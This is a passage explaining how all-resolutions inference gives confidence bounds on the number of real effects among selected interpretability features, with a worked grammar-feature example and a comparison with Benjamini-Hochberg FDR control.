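Suppose a researcher has tested 16,384 features, looks through the results, and picks out 200 whose labels relate to grammar. Of these, 150 have p-values of at most 0.00003. With $u = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is 0.0000305, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most nine of the 150 are true nulls, and therefore that at least 141 of the 200 features have real effects. If they then drop half of the features because the labels look doubtful, they can calculate a new bound for the rest without further correction.

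The method is more cautious than BH. In the earlier example with ten p-values, BH selected eight features at an FDR of 5%. The bound guarantees only three real effects among those eight, and none among the five with the largest p-values. Part of the difference is that the bound holds for the actual list with 95% confidence, while BH controls the FDR only on average.

All-resolutions inference suits features better than cluster inference does, because the sets don't have to be connected in space. A set can contain features with similar directions, features in one layer, or the members of a proposed circuit. The positive dependence condition may fail when a study includes features with opposite effects, such as the "plural" and "singular" ones. Angela Andreella and colleagues published a version in 2023 that sets the limits by permutation instead. Like the FDR, the bound is calculated over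 features rather than mechanisms.
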